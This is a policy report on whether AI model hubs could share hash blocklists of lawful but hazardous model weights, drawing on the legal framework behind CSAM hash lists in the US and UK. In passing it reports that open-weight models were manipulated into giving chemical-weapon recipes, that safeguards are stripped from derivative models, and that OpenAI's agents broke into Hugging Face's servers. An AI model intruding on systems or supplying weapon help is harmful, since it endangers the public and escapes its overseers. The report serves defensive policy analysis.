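# Can model hubs share a blocklist of AI model weights that are hazardous but lawful?

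## What would a shared blocklist of model weights do?

A shared weights blocklist would be a list of fingerprints identifying AI model files that several hosting sites agree to refuse or remove. Platforms already use such lists for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A specialist body confirms that an image shows abuse, software turns the image into a short code, or fingerprint, and every participating platform compares new uploads with the codes. A model blocklist would apply the same routine to AI systems that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. This would be difficult because most of these model files, unlike CSAM, are legal to possess.

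### Weights, hubs and hashes

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine, can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Customers can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, but can't download it. In its second update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an assessment with contributors from about 30 countries, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models and that the gap was shrinking.

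People typically get open-weight models from a model hub, a site that hosts models other people upload. Hugging Face is the largest. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that it hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026, nearly three times the 752,269 that *Models Are Codes* (2024) gave for July 2024. Thousands more arrive every day, too many to review by hand. Smaller hubs include Civitai, which concentrates on image models, and the Chinese hub ModelScope. Many of the models on hubs are derivatives, made by altering another model's weights, usually by training it a little further on new material.

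A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and two different files practically never share one, so a hub can recognise a file without keeping a copy of it. A hash list is a set of hashes of known files that several platforms check uploads against. An altered copy of a listed model has a different hash, so it won't match the list even if it has the same capabilities. Researchers are developing ways to trace a model's ancestry, which could catch some altered copies. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which helps even though people can get round it with some effort. The Institute expects the main barrier to be getting hubs to build them in.

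### What counts as hazardous, and why nobody can take it back

Lawful but hazardous weights are legal to hold and share but could materially help someone cause serious harm. The hazards at issue are help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a September test in which Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could develop exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. The evidence on weapons is harder to weigh. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard got an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot to give out recipes for chemical weapons, but it doesn't report any check of whether the recipes would have worked. Mindgard was testing the developer's own model,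 so the worry extends beyond derivatives.

There is still no agreement on how much help is too much. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found in mid-2025 no common standard for when a model is too dangerous to release, so one company could hold back a model while another released one of similar ability. The report also noted that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking that as evidence of safety.

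The case for acting at the hubs starts with developers' lack of control over how people use open-weight models. When Anthropic learned that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts. It could do so because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. An open-weight model runs on the user's own hardware, so the developer cannot see how it is used and has no account to close. Users can also remove the model's trained safeguards quickly and cheaply, as the UK AI Security Institute points out. Thousands of copies without safeguards are openly available on Hugging Face alone.

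Withdrawing the model does not help much either. CFG says open weights come with "no undo button" because anyone who has downloaded the files can keep, copy and share them indefinitely. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that nobody can roll back a release, but adds that halting downloads can still slow the spread. A blocklist could achieve no more than that. Stokel-Walker notes that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the finished product to everyone. A blocklist could make such ready-made models less widely available.

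### One file through an imagined list

A user might upload a derivative model to hub A and describe it as built for attacking computer networks, and another user might report it. Hub A probably has a rule against such models. Hugging Face's content policy, for example, prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Hub A's moderators would take the file down, compute its hash and send the hash, the file and their reasons to a listing body, meaning whoever decides which files are added to or removed from the list.

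The listing body now has to confirm that the file is what hub A thinks it is. An assessor can check an image by looking at it. IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* describes how an assessor at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, examines each image, and how software automatically generates the hash once the assessor has classified the image as criminal. An assessor can't tell what a model does by looking at its weights, so they have to run the model, give it dangerous requests and judge the answers, or else trust the uploader's description, which may be exaggerated.

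Civitai's experience gives some idea of the work involved. The child-safety organisation Thorn describes it in its *Annual Progress Report* (2025), which covers what AI companies did between April 2024 and April 2025. Civitai had no automated way to test whether the models on its site could produce CSAM, and it lacked the hardware to run such tests at full scale. It relied on users to report models and to supply evidence that the reported model had made the offending images. Users filed 13,156 reports about models. Civitai removed 282 models because they could produce abuse material, and readmitted 15 of those after adding protections. Several reports may concern the same model, so the figures don't give an error rate, but an organisation running a shared blocklist should expect to receive far more reports than it adds models to the list.

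Suppose the listing body confirms the case. It adds the hash to the list, with a date and the kind of hazard, and member hubs B and C receive the update. Neither needs a copy of the model. A week later, someone uploads the same file to hub B under a harmless name, with no description. Hub B computes the hash, finds it on the list and refuses the upload. It also has to check the files it already hosts, because someone may have uploaded a copy before the listing. Civitai runs this kind of search every day against its own list.

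Some hubs could add the check to scans they already run. Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), and it could compare hashes at the same time. Kaggle, another hub, does not publicly document any malware scan of the models its users contribute.

Hub D, which has not joined, takes the file as before.

### What hubs share today

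A shared list is useful only if models that one hub removes tend to stay available on another. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) measured this for image models in *Monet*. Across eight hubs, they collected 23,947 models that developers advertised for services that hub policies prohibit or restrict. Of these, 40.76% were copies that one hub had mirrored from another. The day after Civitai tightened its policy in April 2025, Wang and colleagues saw a mass migration of models to CivArchive, an archive site that publishes no content policy. CivArchive still gave access to 997 models that Civitai had removed. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share identifiers or hashes of models that break their policies, and tell one another which models they have removed.

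Some of Wang and colleagues' findings favour hashes. CivArchive relies on Hugging Face for much of its storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 model files to 942 Hugging Face repositories (folders of files that users publish), which only 424 accounts had filled. Four in five of those repositories had no description or an empty one, and some developers disguised tell-tale words in their models' names. Moderators who search text would miss much of this material, whereas a hash check ignores names and descriptions. A list shared by Civitai and Hugging Face could therefore block some of CivArchive's files even if CivArchive never joined, provided the files are exact copies. These figures come from image models, three quarters of them for sexual or nude pictures, and files that help with cyberattacks or weapons may spread differently.

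Thorn keeps a shared list of hashes of models that reviewers have verified as optimised for producing AI-made CSAM, for instance because someone trained them on abuse images. Invoke, which makes image-generation software that customers can load models into, blocks any upload on the list and rechecks stored models when Thorn adds entries. Thorn recorded that Invoke was using the list in October 2024. By the spring of 2025, Invoke had found no matches on its hosted service, and it collects no figures from the open-source version of its software. Civitai, which uses its own internal list, reported that it had prevented 380 uploads and removed 258 models it already hosted.

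The companies reported all of these numbers themselves. The numbers suggest that matching model files by hash works when a hub is looking for files it has itself removed. The public evidence on matching across companies is much more limited. It comes from one firm, Invoke, which had no hits and does not distribute other people's models as a hub does. The absence of hits could mean that the list deterred people, that they altered their files first, or that nobody with such a model wanted to use Invoke's service.

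Searches of the web, research preprints and news on 4 December 2026 found no shared blocklist of model weights that pose cyber, biological or chemical hazards. Hubs may exchange hashes privately, which a search of public pages would not find.

As far as the public can see, hubs act alone and unevenly. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a derivative model that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber use. It left up other models from the same uploader, including some marketed as unrestricted, as well as models that other developers advertised for attacks. Stokel-Walker asked the company why it had removed that model and not the others, and got no answer.

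### Where the authority would come from

A listing body for CSAM, such as the IWF, lists an image because an assessor has found it to be criminal. A platform that blocks the image is keeping illegal material off its servers, so the listing body does not have to persuade anyone that the image should be removed. Possessing the image is a crime whatever the holder intends to do with it, subject to narrow defences. Lawyers call this per-se illegality, and it lets the assessor judge the file without considering who uploaded it.

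Hazardous weights are mostly legal, and the holder's purpose matters a great deal. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer of 2026, the company used open-weight models to help investigate, because the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. In a July letter described by CBS News, more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, though they conceded that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks". Nvidia, which has since bought Hugging Face, signed the letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days that he doubted open weights would make safeguards easier to develop. A listing body would have to choose what to list despite this disagreement, with no criminal law to settle it.

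Sharing the list also makes each decision matter more. When one hub refuses a lawful file, the uploader can take it to another, but an entry on a shared list blocks the file from every hub that shares the list. The uploader will reasonably ask what right the hubs have to do this.

A shared blocklist could have one of three bases other than existing illegality. Hubs could base it on their own terms of service, which every uploader accepts. A government could classify certain weights under its export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies need a licence to go abroad. Or a legislature could pass a statute that makes some weights unlawful to share or requires hubs to take them down.

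## Why can platforms share hash lists of child sexual abuse images?

American platforms can share hashes of CSAM because Congress has passed laws that support it. Possessing the images is a crime, and a platform that finds one must report it to a nonprofit named in the law. The nonprofit may send hashes to other platforms, and the law shields both from most lawsuits over this work. Britain achieves much the same result with less legislation and more reliance on prosecutors' discretion. For lawful model weights, hubs would need another way to decide what to block, require reports, authorize sharing and limit liability, or they would have to operate without these rules and protections.

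### From possession to hash: the American statutes

Section 2252 of the federal criminal code (U.S. Code, 2023) punishes anyone who knowingly possesses even one item containing a sexually explicit image made with a real minor, or who knowingly accesses such an image intending to view it. The maximum sentence for a first offence is ten years, or 20 if the child was under 12 or had not reached puberty. Distributing such images carries a sentence of at least five years. Section 2252A, *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*, repeats these offences but also covers some computer-made images.

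Both sections give a person charged with possession the same narrow defence. The defendant must have had fewer than three items, shown them to nobody except law enforcement, and acted promptly and in good faith to destroy or report them. This helps someone who stumbles on an image but not someone who keeps a collection, even for research. Congress created the federal possession offence in 1990 for people holding three or more items, then in 1998 lowered the threshold to one and added the defence.

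Under section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent offence must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The CyberTipline is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that receives government funding (Congressional Research Service, 2022). NCMEC must make every report available to a law enforcement agency. "Provider" covers companies that store files for the public, so a model hub that finds an abuse image on its servers probably has the same duty as a social network.

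Providers that knowingly and willfully fail to report can be fined. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) raised the maximum fine for a first failure from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. It also extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and required providers to preserve what they report for a year instead of 90 days.

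Federal law does not make anyone look for the images, however. Section 2258A does not require platforms to monitor users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences. Hash matching is therefore voluntary, but many large platforms do it even though they must report the images they find.

Section 2258C of the U.S. Code, *Use to combat child pornography of technical elements relating to reports*, allows NCMEC to give providers hash values and other identifiers from CyberTipline reports, but not the images themselves, so that providers can stop the online sexual exploitation of children. Providers may use the hashes only for that purpose and are not required to use them. According to notes in the U.S. Code (2022), the 2008 version covered only identifiers for images of an identified child, and Congress extended it in 2018 to identifiers for anything in a CyberTipline report.

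Section 2258B, the U.S. Code's *Limited Liability for the Reporting, Storage, and Handling of Certain Visual Depictions*, bars civil claims and criminal charges that arise from a provider's reporting and preservation work. A provider loses this protection if it engages in intentional misconduct, acts with actual malice or reckless disregard of a substantial risk of physical injury, or acts for an unrelated purpose. Section 2258D protects NCMEC on similar terms. Neither list of exceptions includes ordinary negligence, so if an NCMEC analyst carelessly misclassified someone's lawful photograph, that person would probably have no claim for damages. Congress extended protection to NCMEC's contractors in 2024, but they lose it if they are negligent, and they must encrypt the material and undergo an annual security audit.

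Providers' legal protection covers reporting and preserving material, but does not mention refusing an upload or closing an account. For those decisions, an American platform relies on its own terms and the broader legal protection for content moderation, as a hub would when removing a lawful model.

### Why the Constitution allows the offence

The First Amendment normally stops legislatures from making it a crime to own a picture. The exception for child sexual abuse images comes from *New York v. Ferber*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1982. Paul Ferber, a Manhattan bookshop owner, had sold two films to an undercover officer. New York prohibited distributing material that showed children in sexual conduct, even if it wasn't obscene, and the Court had to decide whether the First Amendment allowed this.

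The Court upheld the law. It regarded the protection of children from sexual exploitation as a goal "of surpassing importance", and it tied the images to the abuse in several ways. They are a permanent record of the abuse, and circulating them makes the harm to the child worse. Selling them gives people a financial motive to abuse more children. Producers work in secret, but sellers need to be visible to find customers, so targeting distribution may be the only practical way to stop production. The Court judged the value of the images to be "exceedingly modest, if not *de minimis*". It declined to use the test for obscenity because that test is based on a work's effect on its audience and its artistic merit, neither of which shows whether someone hurt a child to make it.

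Very little of this reasoning applies to model weights. Training a model to find software flaws abuses nobody, and downloading it does not harm a victim again. The model may also help people defend a network. The argument about distributors partly applies, because although a criminal can run a model in private, anyone who wants to give it to thousands of strangers needs a public place to put it.

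*Ferber* dealt with selling. The Court took up private possession in *Osborne v. Ohio* in 1990, after police found four photographs in a man's home. A ban on possession was harder to justify because the Court had ruled in 1969 that states could not punish people for having obscene material at home (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The Court distinguished the Georgia law in that earlier case, which was meant to keep obscenity from poisoning its viewers' minds, from Ohio's, which was meant to protect children and destroy the market for the pictures. Ohio argued that sellers had gone underground since *Ferber*, and the Court observed that 19 states had by then found it necessary to ban possession. A ban would also encourage people to destroy the pictures they had. Congress made possession a federal offence seven months after the decision.

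Justice William Brennan, writing for the three dissenters, thought Ohio's law was so broad that it might cover pictures of fashion models in semitransparent clothing. *Child Pornography and the Right to Privacy* (Quigley, 1991) also criticised the decision as a significant inroad on the rights to speech and privacy.

In 2002, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* limited how far the ban could extend. Congress had expanded it in 1996 to cover images that only appeared to show a minor, including ones made entirely by computer. In findings reprinted in the U.S. Code, Congress argued that such images stimulate abusers just as real ones do and that abusers use them to seduce children. The Supreme Court struck the expansion down. It reasoned that *Ferber* had rested on how the pictures were made, and that a purely virtual image is made without a child. It also held that the possibility of a viewer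 later committing a crime was too indirect a reason for a ban.

That ruling makes it harder to justify treating hazardous weights like CSAM, because the harm from a hazardous model also depends on what users later do with it. If courts treat weights as speech, which is unsettled, a ban on possessing them would resemble the law struck down in 2002 much more than the laws upheld in 1982 and 1990.

Congress passed a narrower law in 2003. It said in its findings that defendants now claimed almost universally that their images could be virtual, and that prosecutors in the western states had been bringing only the clearest cases. Section 2252A now lets a defendant escape conviction on most charges by proving that no actual minor was used, unless the image is an altered picture of an identifiable child. Congress also relied on expert advice that realistic computer-made images would stay prohibitively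 expensive for the foreseeable future. Image generators have since made them cheap, so the Court's distinction between real and virtual images now affects a large and growing body of material.

### The British arrangement

Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment, and its offences are wider than those in the United States. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes possession itself a crime. Since 1994 both have also covered "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs. A fully synthetic image that is lawful in the United States may therefore be illegal in Britain, so the operators of an international list have to choose which law to apply or label entries so that members can choose.

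In *R v Bowden*, the Court of Appeal held that a person who downloads a child sexual abuse image from the internet makes a new copy and so commits the offence of making an image. This caused a problem for IWF analysts, who have to open suspected images to classify them, because doing so looked very much like the same offence.

Parliament dealt with part of the problem in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which created a defence for people who need to make an image in order to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The Crown Prosecution Service and the police chiefs' association dealt with the rest in a memorandum of understanding, which explains how they will treat people who come across such images in their work and handle them in order to report them. It also recognises the IWF as a place to report to. The memorandum doesn't change the law or grant immunity, so prosecutors could still bring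 a case against someone who copied images carelessly or kept them too long.

The IWF, which depends largely on fees from internet companies, runs one of the world's main hash lists under a statutory defence and an official memorandum on how prosecutors will use their discretion. This has some relevance to weights, because it shows that a government can give a listing body a fair amount of reassurance without a full statutory scheme like the American one. But that reassurance concerns whether the listing body will itself be prosecuted. The reason for listing an image still comes from the 1978 Act, not from the memorandum.

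### How an image gets onto a list

An IWF analyst assesses images from public reports and the organisation's own searches. The analyst decides whether each image shows a child and breaks UK law, then grades it using the categories English courts use for sentencing. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sadism and sexual activity with an animal. Category B covers other sexual activity, and category C covers the remaining indecent images. The grade is attached to the hash so that member companies can see how serious the entry is.

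American platforms commonly use a different grid, which separates younger children from those who have reached puberty, and sexual acts from the lascivious display of a child's body. The age division matters because an analyst can be sure that a six-year-old is a child but can't reliably tell a girl of 17 from a woman of 19. If the picture leaves the person's age in doubt, someone has to identify the person or leave the picture off the list.

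Both organisations have millions of hashes. At NCMEC, more than one analyst reviews a file before its hash goes on the list shared with platforms. In 2023 an outside company, Concentrix, audited NCMEC's list and found that 99.99% of the files it reviewed met the federal legal definition. NCMEC commissioned the audit, and a review of listed files can't show how many abuse images the list misses. Still, very few content moderation systems come close to that accuracy.

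Platforms can share hash lists of child sexual abuse images partly because a trained person can usually classify an image in seconds, and a second person can check the classification by looking at the same image. Two people testing the same AI model, however, may get different results if they ask it different questions.

Platforms also often use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. One human review can therefore be enough to catch many slightly different copies, whereas an ordinary hash of a model file matches only exact copies.

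### What illegality does for the people who keep the list

The most obvious benefit of having a law is that analysts don't have to invent a definition. Ferber's trial shows how much the definition matters. On the basis of the same two films, the jury acquitted him of promoting an obscene performance but convicted him under a provision that did not require obscenity. To decide whether the films were obscene, jurors had to weigh community standards and artistic value. Under the other provision, they had to decide what the films showed and how old the performers were. An analyst at NCMEC answers the same kind of factual questions about an image, and can point to an act of Congress if anyone objects to those criteria. A body that listed hazardous model weights would have to write and defend its own definition.

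Illegality also lets the analyst ignore why somebody has the file. Larry Matthews, an American radio journalist, argued that he had exchanged abuse images online while researching a story. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2000 and held that the First Amendment gave him no defence, whatever his reasons. In Britain, the 1988 Act does allow a defence of "legitimate reason". A university lecturer tried to use it in *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions*, saying that he had downloaded images for academic research, but the magistrate did not believe him. The High Court accepted that genuine research could qualify but told courts to be sceptical. The holder has to prove his reason at trial, so IWF analysts don't have to consider it before listing an image.

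A body that lists hazardous weights can't so easily ignore why someone wants a file, because a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with their owners' permission, may want the same file as a criminal hacker. It could grant exceptions to approved users, but a hash check at upload can't identify who will later download the model.

A platform that deletes a correctly listed image of child sexual abuse takes nothing the user was entitled to keep. *Osborne* rejected even a private interest in keeping such images at home, and the statutory defence can protect people who destroy them. By contrast, a developer whose lawful model is deleted may lose months of work, customers and a place in the market, and could sue over those losses, whether or not the claim succeeded.

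The protection for people who handle and share this material also matters in lawsuits. Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer who testified as an expert witness for defendants, edited stock photographs of two girls into sexual images to show courts how hard it was to tell real pictures from fakes. The girls sued under section 2252A, which lets victims claim damages. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 award to them, even though Boland had made the images as trial exhibits. No statute shielded him from the suit, but one does shield NCMEC's staff, who handle real abuse images every day.

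Sharing a hash is less risky than sharing a picture, since nobody can turn the hash back into a viewable image. The main remaining risk to the sharer is a claim from someone whose file was wrongly listed, and section 2258D blocks most such claims against NCMEC. An organisation that circulated a list of AI models it considered dangerous would have no comparable protection. If it wrongly told a dozen companies that a developer's lawful model was a cyberweapon, the developer might sue, and the organisation would have to defend the case under ordinary defamation law.

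Finally, courts enforce the definition. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Supreme Court upheld Ohio's power to ban possession but reversed Osborne's conviction and sent the case back, because the trial judge had not told the jury that it must find the photographs lewd. Ohio's supreme court had read that requirement into the statute to stop it covering innocent nudity. That narrower reading then guided everyone who had to apply the law, including people deciding what to report.

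But this safeguard is weaker for a list than it first appears. Courts seldom decide whether a hash belongs on a list, because a person whose upload is removed usually faces no charge and has no hearing. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that Google's software had flagged photographs a San Francisco father took of his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore his account. The software was a classifier that detects new abuse images, which makes more mistakes than hash matching, but the father would have had no better recourse if a hash list had flagged his photographs.

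### The Wikipedia block

The IWF made the best-known error by a listing body on 5 December 2008, when it added a Wikipedia article to its list of web addresses. British internet providers use this list, which is separate from the hash list, to block pages. The article was about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions whose original cover shows a naked girl. A member of the public had reported the picture, and IWF analysts judged it potentially illegal, at the lowest of the five levels of seriousness then in use.

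The block removed the article's text along with the picture. To filter Wikipedia, several providers also routed all their customers' traffic to the site through a few shared IP addresses. This had the unintended effect that Wikipedia could no longer tell one British user from another. When its volunteers blocked a vandal, they also blocked thousands of other people from editing.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, protested, and the IWF reviewed its decision. The review confirmed that the image potentially broke the 1978 Act. The IWF's board still took the page off the list on 9 December, because the image had existed for a long time and was widely available. It added that it would not list other copies hosted abroad but would still assess any hosted in Britain.

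The IWF unblocked the page because blocking it did more harm than good, but never conceded that its analysts had misread the law. Even with a criminal statute to rely on, the people who kept the list had to judge whether blocking an entry was worth the consequences, and they changed their answer within four days because of a public argument. A body that lists model weights would face this judgment constantly, because most popular open-weight models are already widely available, which was the IWF's reason for unblocking the album cover.

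The episode also shows why the form of the list matters. Blocking the album cover by its hash would have removed the picture and left the article readable. Hashes of model files are similarly precise, so a hub could block one file without blocking the developer's documentation, code or other models.

### Is NCMEC part of the government?

The duties and protections that Congress gives NCMEC strengthen the American scheme, but they also make NCMEC more like a government agency, which would have to respect the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

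In *United States v. Ackerman*, AOL's software compared the attachments to a customer's email with hashes of images that its staff had previously identified as CSAM. One of the four attachments matched. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four attachments without a warrant. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity, or at least had acted as the government's agent. The opinion, by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, relied on special powers and duties that Congress had given to no other private body. Providers must report to NCMEC, it must pass the reports on, and it may lawfully receive images that would be illegal for anyone else to possess. The court also held that NCMEC had carried out a search, because it went further than AOL by opening the email and the three unmatched attachments.

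The same court upheld Ackerman's conviction in 2020 because NCMEC had acted in good faith based on its understanding of the law at the time. The finding about NCMEC's status still stands, but it binds only the federal courts in six western and central states.

Congress amended the statutes two years after the 2016 ruling. The notes in the U.S. Code show that it rewrote the passage about forwarding reports, which now begins by describing NCMEC's "clearinghouse role as a private, nonprofit organization". It made similar changes to section 2258D, and it made sharing hashes with law enforcement optional for NCMEC instead of required. These changes look like a response to Gorsuch, but probably an incomplete one, because NCMEC must still make every report available to the police, and that requirement was a large part of his reasoning.

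Appeals courts have also disagreed about how much a hash match proves. One held in 2018, in *United States v. Reddick*, that a detective could open a file without a warrant after Microsoft's software had matched it, because the match had already revealed what was inside. Another held in 2021, in *United States v. Wilson*, that an agent needed a warrant to open attachments that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had looked at. Under the second ruling, a match gives investigators good reason to ask for a warrant.

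This helps explain why section 2258A does not require platforms to search. If it did, defendants could argue that every match came from a government search without a warrant, which could put prosecutions at risk.

Criminal evidence would matter less for a weights blocklist, because nobody would go to prison for uploading a lawful file, but a similar trade-off would remain. If Congress named a listing body for models, made hubs report to it and shielded it from lawsuits, as it did for NCMEC, a court might treat the body's decisions as the government's own. Because the listed files are lawful, the First Amendment would then apply, and the body would have to justify each entry as a government restriction on what people may publish.

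## Are any model weights already illegal to possess or share?

Britain has passed a law that makes some model weights illegal to possess. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers anything made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, which can include a model file. The offence had probably not taken effect by November 2026, and it does not cover weights that help with cyberattacks or weapons. Some older criminal laws could apply to those weights, but they depend mostly on the intent of the person sharing the file, which a hash can't record.

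### The offence of having an image generator

Parliament was closing a gap in British law, which already banned computer-made abuse images but not the models used to make them. The government's *child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) describes offenders who further train ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child. Some sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found an anonymous webpage with links to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims.

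Section 72 adds sections 46A to 46C to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 46A makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating abuse images or facilitating their creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, the same as for possessing the images.

A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. Model weights are information in electronic form, and a website that runs a model for paying visitors is a service. LoRAs, the small add-on files that many people share on image-model hubs, hold only changes to another model and can't make a picture by themselves, but the word "facilitating" should cover them too.

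The offence applies only if someone made or adapted the file for that use. Parliament used the same words in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which defines an offensive weapon as an article made or adapted for causing injury, or one that the person carrying it intends to use that way. Courts treat a flick knife as made for causing injury, and a deliberately broken bottle as adapted for it. A kitchen knife is neither, so prosecutors have to prove that its carrier intended to injure someone with it. Section 46A doesn't cover files that someone only intends to use for making abuse images. Someone who keeps a general image model for that purpose therefore doesn't commit this offence, although making such an image is a separate offence.

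Once a file meets the test, the holder's reasons hardly matter, because the test depends on the purpose for which the file was made, and that doesn't change when the file is passed on. The new offence therefore makes these files almost illegal per se, as the images are, and a listing body could rely on it in much the same way.

An assessor would still have to establish that purpose, perhaps from the training images, the name and description the maker gave the model, or the sample pictures posted with it. Thorn already applies nearly the same test to its own list of models.

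The Act does not specify how dominant the purpose must be. Someone might tune a model on a large collection of lawful adult pornography that also contains abuse images, then claim to have wanted only the lawful part. According to the factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models specifically for abuse material and "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act contains neither statement, so a court would have to decide whether one purpose among several is enough.

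The definition of the images also varies within the United Kingdom. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it includes "prohibited images", which cover drawings and cartoons. In Scotland, the Act covers only photographs and images that look like photographs. A model tuned to draw sexual cartoons of children could therefore fall under the offence in England but not in Scotland. A British listing body would have to record which definition each entry met.

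### Defences for holders and hosts

A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. This might help somebody who downloaded hundreds of models, one of which had a misleading name. The maker of a generator cannot use this defence. Another defence protects a person who received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Act also has defences for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, and for the work of the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

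Section 46B separately protects any service available over the internet, which would include a model hub. A service that stores a file for a user commits no offence if it didn't know, when the user provided the file, that it was or contained a generator. Once it finds out, the service must promptly remove the file or disable access to it. The protection doesn't apply if the user was acting under the service's authority or control.

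A shared list could change a hub's legal position, because the protection depends on what the hub knows. Suppose a hub checks an upload against the list, finds that it matches a verified generator and accepts it anyway. The hub would struggle to claim afterwards that it didn't know. If it had never checked, it would probably have kept its protection until someone told it about the file, because section 46B does not require hubs to search. A careless hub could therefore take on more legal risk by joining the list than by staying out. A manager who consented to ignoring the match could also be personally guilty, since section 46C extends a company's offence to officers who consent to it or connive at it.

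British law has less power over hubs based abroad. Under the Act, UK nationals and companies formed under UK law can commit the offence abroad, but Hugging Face and Civitai are American companies. A court might have to decide whether an American hub supplies a file in England when somebody there downloads it.

### When the offence starts

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, as the law firm DWF notes in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but most of it needs regulations to take effect. Under section 255, the Secretary of State chooses when section 72 starts, and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland choose when the parallel offences there start. The official online copy still marked all three offences as "prospective" in late August.

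Another summary by DWF lists "image generators" among the provisions that started on 29 June. That item appears under intimate image abuse, so it probably refers not to section 72 but to a separate offence concerning nudification tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on that offence in October. In November, Jill Powell's *MOJ circular* reported a Ministry of Justice notice that four other sections of the Act were in force. Section 72 was not one of them. Unless ministers have since brought it into force, a person in England can still lawfully possess a model tuned to make abuse images, but cannot lawfully use it to make them.

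Parliament treated nudification tools differently. The government's summary of the Act lists making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply them as crimes, but does not mention possession. A hub would still have a reason to remove these tools, because it supplies files to everyone who visits.

### Why testers needed permission

Testing whether a model can produce abuse images requires prompting it for them, and if it generates one, the tester has made an illegal image. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed.

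Section 72 would add to the problem by also making it a crime to possess some of the models. A tester could argue that the work was for preventing crime, but would have to prove this in court after being charged, and most companies would want permission beforehand.

The bill already allowed the Secretary of State to authorise tests of suspected generators. In November 2025, the government proposed replacing that power with a broader one that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Under the scheme described in the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether anyone could use it for that, whatever its maker intended. A developer can therefore test a general model for a dangerous capability even though the capability alone doesn't make the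 model illegal.

The Secretary of State decides who may test, can attach conditions and fees to the permission, and can withdraw it. Regulations may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), gives AI developers and the IWF as examples of bodies that ministers could authorise. In it, the government also promises a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and support for the researchers.

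The IWF could therefore become one of the few organisations able to confirm by direct testing that a model belongs on a list. The American statutes behind NCMEC's work don't give developers a similar permission to generate abuse images, so American reviewers have to rely more on a model's training data and description. Testing for cyber or biological hazards doesn't usually require committing a crime, but a government could use the same kind of scheme to vet the testers.

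### The European ban and American laws

From 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, will ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act's prohibitions cover putting systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but not merely possessing a file. Companies that break a prohibition risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

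It is unclear how the ban applies to weights on a hub. According to the AI Act's introductory text, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A file in a repository may therefore be outside the ban until someone builds an app around it. Some hubs also host demonstration pages where visitors can run a model, which look much more like systems. The Act's exemption for open-source software wouldn't protect such a page, because it doesn't cover prohibited systems. However, the rules on marketing a system concern commercial activity, so they may not cover a hobbyist who gives a file away.

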